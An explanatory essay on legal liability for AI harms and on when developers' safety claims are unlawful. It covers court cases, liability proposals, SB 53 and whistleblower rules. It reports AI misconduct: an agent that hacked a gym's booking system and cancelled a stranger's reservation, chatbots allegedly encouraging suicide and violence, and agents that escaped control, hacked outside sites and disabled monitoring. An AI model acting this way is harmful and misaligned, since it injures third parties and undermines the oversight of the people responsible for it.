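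Claimants may struggle to show what happened inside a model, but they don't always have to. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer from a conversation that lasted months.

### The gym class

In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported that an AI agent had hacked a gym's booking system. The agent's user, an AI company employee identified only as Andrew, had asked it to book him a morning class. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source, and he ran it on Anthropic's Claude.

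The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. According to The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, Andrew then asked whether it could move him to the top of the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. To test whether it could cancel other people's reservations, the agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. This worked and moved Andrew up to third. When he told the agent to undo the cancellation, it said it could not. It apologised, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reported, and at his request drafted an email to the software provider about the flaw. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*.

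The agent cannot be sued, because "only a legal person can be liable at law," according to the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney, quoted in TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. Those who could be liable are Andrew, Anthropic, the developers of OpenClaw, and the gym or its software provider.

In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Engadget doubted that Andrew could have been more careful, since companies constantly advertise agents as a way to make bookings. That is a good defence of his first request, but a weaker one of his second, when he asked the agent to help him jump a queue after it had told him it could get round the gym's limits.

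The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cyber security, described the incident as goal misalignment, a problem with how the agent pursued its task. But its notice advised users to give agents only low-risk tasks and approve what they do, and online services to check their software for weaknesses. It included no advice for the company that trained the model. Andrew's task, booking a gym class, was already low-risk, so the advice to give agents only such tasks would not have helped him much.

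The person who lost a place in the queue would probably have no worthwhile claim, since negligence and product liability mainly compensate for injury and property damage. Suppose instead that an agent did the same thing to a clinic's waiting list, and the delay left a patient seriously ill. The table shows how the patient's claim might be decided under general principles of American law. Andrew ran OpenClaw himself, so the deployer in the table is an imaginary company that sells the agent as a service.

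| Defendant | Negligence | Strict liability | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Plausible if he asked to jump the queue after seeing how the agent worked | Unlikely | No, because he sold nothing |
| Deployer | Strong if it let the agent cancel bookings without approval | Possible only if running agents counts as abnormally dangerous | Plausible if the service counts as a product |
| Model developer | Plausible if it knew its models exploited such flaws and took too little care | Possible only if building such models counts as abnormally dangerous | Plausible if the model counts as a product and a safer design was available |
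| Booking company | Strong, because checking who may cancel a booking is a basic precaution | No, because booking software is not abnormally dangerous | Plausible if the software counts as a product |

The effect of the lawyers' descriptions would depend on the rule. In a negligence case, they affect whose carelessness the court examines. "He told it to jump the queue" directs attention to the user, "the system had no lock" to the booking company, and "the model hacked a clinic" to the developer. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, so it would find it hard to argue in a later case that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

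Under strict liability, the parties would argue over whether the dangerous activity was training the model or letting it act on a website. In a product liability case, they would argue over whether the defect was in the model, the agent software or the booking system. A court could also find several defendants liable and divide the damages among them.

### Duties by role

Business software companies want the law to define each type of company's duties in advance. In *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, Craig Albright, writing for the trade association BSA, argues that a developer can assess the risks of training a model, while a deployer understands how people use it. A bank that buys an AI tool to detect fraud, for example, knows things about its customers and procedures that the developer doesn't. Albright therefore argues that each company should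 answer for what it can control. If the law blurs the roles, he writes, one company may be blamed for another's actions while the other escapes blame.

BSA accepts that both developers and deployers should have a duty of care, which would make them liable for carelessness. It opposes strict liability and product liability for AI because they base liability on outcomes instead of conduct. Albright compares a developer to a bakery's egg supplier, who should not have to pay when the bakery undercooks its pies.

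The comparison doesn't show that product liability would be unfair. The supplier would normally have a good defence under product liability too, since an egg that needs cooking isn't defective. If the eggs were contaminated in a way that proper cooking couldn't fix, most people would want the supplier to pay. AI cases are difficult when it is unclear whether the model is more like the egg that needs cooking or the contaminated one.

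In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object that companies push responsibility onto users, who have the least control. They quote Altman telling the Senate in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Another example is the small notice under ChatGPT's answers, which says it can make mistakes and tells people to check important information. Maitra and colleagues argue that this leaves users to catch errors in text the system presents confidently. They don't excuse deliberate misuse, but they want remedies aimed at companies, such as compensation and product recalls.

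BSA's principle doesn't require blame to move to users. Andrew controlled what he asked for and what access he gave the agent, but not whether Claude would test a security flaw on a stranger's booking, so by BSA's own reasoning Anthropic should be responsible for that. The danger is that a company applying the principle can make itself appear to have less control by writing terms of use that forbid whatever might go wrong, even though those terms give the customer no more power over the model.

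### What experts expect of each role

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT researchers, compared expert opinion on who is responsible for AI risks with what companies publish about those risks. It began with a survey of 272 AI risk experts, who rated how responsible each type of organisation was for addressing each of 24 risks. The five-point scale combined the organisation's obligation to lead, its ability to help and its part in causing the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, received the highest ratings.

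The researchers then examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They recorded whether each company acknowledged each risk. Almost all of the 100 largest were deployers, and the table gives examples from that group.

| Risk | Deployers' responsibility, out of 5 | Deployers that acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
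| Several AI systems interacting badly | 4.7 | 1% |
| Environmental harm | 4.6 | 15% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 4.3 | 16% |
| Discrimination | 4.3 | 43% |
| Users relying on AI too much or unsafely | 4.1 | 6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.7 | 0% |

Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how responsible a company was for a risk and whether it acknowledged that risk. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which AI acts against human goals. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded at the time.

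A company may acknowledge a risk without acting on it. The researchers hoped to match companies' precautions to particular risks, but most descriptions were too vague, so they could establish only that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some kind of mitigation. A company may also manage a risk well without discussing it.

The expert ratings support BSA's view that deployers have serious duties, but they don't support reducing developers' responsibility. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so experts could rate both the developer and the deployer as highly responsible for the same risk, and these ratings suggest they often did.

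### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, they claim strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also claim negligence.

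In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI described the case as misuse and denied causing Raine's death. It pointed out that its terms required under-18s to have a parent's consent and banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

Parts of OpenAI's answer to the family's lawsuit are hard to reconcile with what the company told the public. The answer included "unforeseeable" use among its defences, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise people who expressed suicidal thoughts and direct them to help, so it had plainly foreseen conversations of this kind. The answer also focused mainly on the user's conduct, whereas on the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote on its website that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones.

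The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because a safeguard can be weak and a user can break the rules. Lawyers also tend to plead every available defence, since they may lose any they leave out. The 100 referrals may help either side. They show that a safeguard operated, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and the conversations continued.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases so that one court could handle their shared issues, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported. The cases were to be on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

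In one of the coordinated cases, it is harder to argue that the victim misused ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate can argue that she never agreed to ChatGPT's terms and did nothing wrong. Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court, where a judge ruled in April that the parallel case was not a reason to dismiss the suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* makes clear that the ruling was about whether both cases could proceed, so it is little help in predicting who will win.

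### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI has a broader defence that would rule out product liability claims altogether, if courts accepted it. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI's use of the word "product" for ChatGPT in its publicity doesn't settle the legal question. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat ideas and information as products, partly to protect free speech.

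Another federal judge in Florida had already taken a middle position in a case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. As quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its distinction is hard to apply to *Raine* because a chatbot's design is difficult to separate from its words. An app that fails to check a user's age has a design problem, but a harmful answer is both an expression and a result of how the developer trained the model.

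A lawsuit filed in late October 2026 uses OpenAI's own rules to argue that a safer design was possible. Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its guidance on medical advice is weaker. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

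That is good evidence that OpenAI could have set a stricter rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have been better overall. A ban on discussing medication would also stop useful answers, and OpenAI says over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since withdrawn. The withdrawal may reassure current users, but it doesn't answer the claim that the model was defective when she used it.

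### Shields, safe harbours and strict liability

Legislators and scholars have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for harm caused by AI systems. A liability shield blocks certain lawsuits, while a safe harbour protects only companies that meet a set standard.

| Proposal | Effect | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (US Senate, 2025) | Shields developers that publish details of their models from some suits when professionals, such as doctors, use them | Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican |
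| Certification | Protects developers certified by an approved private body from claims over customers' misuse | *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* |
| Duty of care with listed precautions | A company that takes the listed steps can be presumed to have been careful | BSA |
| Duty of care without a safe harbour | Careless companies stay liable even if they followed AI regulations | Amodei |
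| AI LEAD Act (US Senate, 2025) | Treats AI systems as products and lets people sue over defects | Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican |
| Strict liability for the most dangerous AI | Developers pay without proof of carelessness | The legal scholar Gabriel Weil |

The case for a safe harbour is that developers will take known precautions more readily if doing so protects them from unpredictable lawsuits. The value of a safe harbour depends on the quality of the standard. According to BSA, Colorado's AI law presumes that developers and deployers used reasonable care if they took the actions listed for them. If a list goes out of date, a company could follow it while ignoring a new danger it knew about. Amodei's version avoids this problem but gives companies less certainty.

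If a certification scheme protected developers against claims over "misuse", it would also matter much more whether a harm was described that way. OpenAI called Adam Raine's conversations misuse, while his parents call them the foreseeable result of a bad design. Under such a scheme, a court might have to settle that dispute before deciding whether the family had a case.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm even when nobody can specify which precautions are reasonable. But the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens.

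Nuclear liability law is another model. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. This helps victims get paid quickly but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does not limit the actual damage. A nuclear operator also remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues would apply that principle to AI developers, which would make it much harder for them to avoid liability by blaming a user.

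Congress has not agreed even on the narrower question of what duties technology companies have to children. Axios reported that a Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care when they design features that increase children's use, while the House passed a bill without that duty. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but a separate directive that applies from December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial software, including AI. That directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it might have helped the hypothetical clinic patient but not the person who lost a place in the gym queue.

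## When is a misleading safety claim unlawful, and who can check it?

A developer can break American law by making misleading safety claims, even if its models never hurt anyone. Which law applies depends mostly on the audience, and all of the laws are easier to enforce against precise claims than vague ones. By early December 2026, California and other states had sued OpenAI for misleading the public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. No court appears to have ruled that either company's safety claims were unlawful.

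### The laws and their audiences

In the table, a "material" fact is one important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision.

| Law | Audience | What the claimant must prove | Who can bring a case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the developer's management of it, or its compliance with its own framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
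| Federal Trade Commission Act | Consumers | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material | FTC | Usually an order to stop, then over $50,000 per violation for breaking the order |
| California's unfair competition law | The public | A business practice likely to deceive the public | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, people who lost money or property | Court orders, and up to $2,500 per violation in government cases |
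| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of newly offered shares | The offering documents misstated a material fact or left out a required one | Those buyers | Compensation, up to the offer price |
| Securities rule 10b-5 | People who trade the shares | A deliberate or reckless falsehood about a material fact; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission, prosecutors | Compensation, fines, up to 20 years in prison |
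| Federal false-statements law | Congress and federal agencies | A knowing and wilful falsehood about a material fact | Justice Department | Fines, up to five years in prison |

Only SB 53 was written for AI. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't limit where a developer makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, so a remark in an interview could count as well as one in a system card. An exaggerated warning could also break the law, because it too would be false.

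SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who honestly repeated a false claim without checking it could therefore still put the company in breach. Legislators added this exemption late, among the changes they made to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law bars every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to developers above its revenue threshold.

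The false-statements law covers congressional investigations, but it is less clear whether it covers an ordinary hearing on whether to pass a law. A witness under oath at such a hearing can still commit perjury. Perjury is hard to prove against a vague witness, because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. Altman said under oath in 2023 that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". His answer did not mention extinction, but what it did say was true. Under the 1973 ruling, it was up to the senators to ask a more precise question.

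### Why vague claims usually escape

Suppose a large developer made two claims:

- **Vague:** "Safety is central to our work."
- **Precise:** "Our bioweapon filters checked every conversation last year."

Suppose also that the filters had been off for some conversations, as Anthropic's were for contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed that lapse itself. Both claims in this example are invented.

The vague claim probably wouldn't break any of the six laws. Nobody can say what would make it false, and courts generally assume that reasonable people don't rely on boasts of this kind, which lawyers call puffery. The claim might become misleading if the company used it alongside more specific false claims.

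The precise claim is false, so the outcome depends on what else each law requires. Under SB 53, the company would have a good defence if it had checked its records and found nothing wrong, but a poor one if nobody had looked. The FTC would not have to prove that the company knew about the lapse, and it normally presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to consumers. If the claim appeared in a prospectus, investors could sue the company even over an honest mistake, provided the error was material. If it appeared in a blog post, they would have to prove under rule 10b-5 that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless. To convict a witness who repeated the claim to a congressional investigation, a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness knew it was false.

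Forecasts carry less legal risk for a company because a prediction can turn out wrong without having been false when the company made it. Securities law gives forecasts extra protection if the company includes meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial share offerings from that protection, but courts apply a similar rule of their own.

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court said that a company's opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. One example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer. By analogy, "we think our models are safe" could mislead investors if the company had skipped tests that investors would expect. But *Omnicare* concerned investors. A state that punished a developer's opinion about extinction would probably face a free-speech challenge,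 because American courts protect political opinion more strongly than advertising.

### Allegations and inquiries so far

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. If he did, the ambiguity would probably help OpenAI, even though OpenAI wrote the framework, because an unclear commitment can be harder to enforce.

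The FTC's inquiry began in the summer and became public on 30 September, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Two weeks later the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported. A spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC asked for some of the companies' marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what a company advertised with what its staff knew at the time. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of deception.

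In a letter of 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" from its account of the Hugging Face attack and of recklessly continuing tests after it had detected rogue behaviour, Business Standard reported. An openly marked redaction is not a false statement. Hawley also demanded records and answers by 1 October, and a knowingly false answer could be a crime because his subcommittee is conducting an investigation.

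States have gone further than federal officials. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT while "concealing serious risks" and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state later asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported. In October, eight more states sued under consumer protection laws over harm to ChatGPT's users.

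### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state uses the warnings to argue that OpenAI could foresee the attack, which would be harder to argue against a company that had never mentioned the danger. It uses the attack to argue that the assurances were misleading.

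The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts these allegations, they would be strong evidence against a claim of constant oversight. A claim of "strict control" is vaguer. The state was also paraphrasing, so OpenAI's exact words will matter. The case would be much weaker if it rested on statements like one by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

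OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and he pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A false statement by OpenAI would still be false if other companies had the same problem. The later reports are a better answer to the charge of secrecy, but they don't show that OpenAI's statements before July were accurate.

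The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law also covers breaches of other laws. But the older unfair competition law has practical advantages, because the state would not have to connect each statement to a catastrophe or overcome SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Its penalties are smaller, but 400 violations would cost as much as one maximum fine under SB 53, and a court that counted each customer separately might find many more.

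### Who can check a claim

The people with the best access to the evidence usually have the least freedom to publish it.

| Checker | Access | Paid by | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers submit voluntarily | Taxpayers | Limited by trade secrets law |
| FTC and attorneys general | Documents they can demand | Taxpayers | They often reveal little until they sue |
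| Third-party evaluators | Whatever the developer allows, plus public evidence | Donors, governments or developers | Depends on the agreement with the developer |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Set by each developer's arrangement | Usually the developer | They report to a committee of the developer's board |
| Safety employees | Internal systems and records | The developer | SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company |

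Even a government that can issue subpoenas may struggle to get information. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A judge can settle such disputes, but that takes time.

Government testers, evaluators and auditors have no agreed test. In an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, said that AI has no universal standards for testing safety and security, unlike restaurants, finance or aviation. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, and a company that chooses its evaluator can pick one whose methods suit it.

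Payment makes this worse, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the next contract, even if nobody asks it to change its findings. Kierans and colleagues observe that verifying safety now falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they contract to test finished products. Refusing payment helps, but it doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR, for example, has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to see the company's internal data, and the public got a redacted version of its report.

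Conrad Stosz of Transluce asked in the same Associated Press story whether embedded evaluators would get access "in a way that does not undermine their independence and credibility". Transluce has worked with OpenAI but revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, so an evaluator can evidently embarrass a company it has worked with. But those attacks hit websites outside OpenAI, and a flaw visible only inside the company would have been much easier to keep private.

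A regulator could reduce these problems by assigning evaluators to companies, collecting the evaluators' fees from the industry as a whole and setting publication rules before the work begins. Amodei's November principles would do part of this by giving the government a say in who the auditors are.

### Employees as whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes check safety claims that outsiders can't. SB 53 gives its fullest protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. They are protected even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

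A developer may not punish such an employee or use a contract to prevent the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

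Other employees can still report breaches of the law under California's general whistleblower statute. But SB 53 gives less protection to an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law, and its whistleblower rules don't cover contractors. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. The staff who told Axios about unreleased models in November therefore took a risk that they might have avoided by going to the attorney general. But the public would probably then have learned much less, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of them each year.

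### Could these rules make companies say less?

If a company can be fined for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its lawyers may advise executives to avoid the subject. SB 53's publication duties limit this, but they don't cover interviews or essays, so executives could still avoid the subject in those. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

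The evidence so far is against the strong version of this argument. Developers' warnings grew louder in the year SB 53 took effect, and Amodei published two long essays on the danger. The law plainly didn't silence executives, though nobody knows what they would have said without it.

More likely, companies will disclose less detail, and OpenAI's experience gives others a reason to be careful. In September it promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. In October it reported that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and California cited that report in its lawsuit the next month. A general warning about loss of control would have given the state much less to use.

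Kierans and colleagues expect thorough documentation to help responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that aviation's strict documentation rules helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But detailed records protect a company only if they show it took good precautions. A developer with something to hide would still do better to say little, so voluntary disclosure is likely to be least informative about the companies that most need checking.
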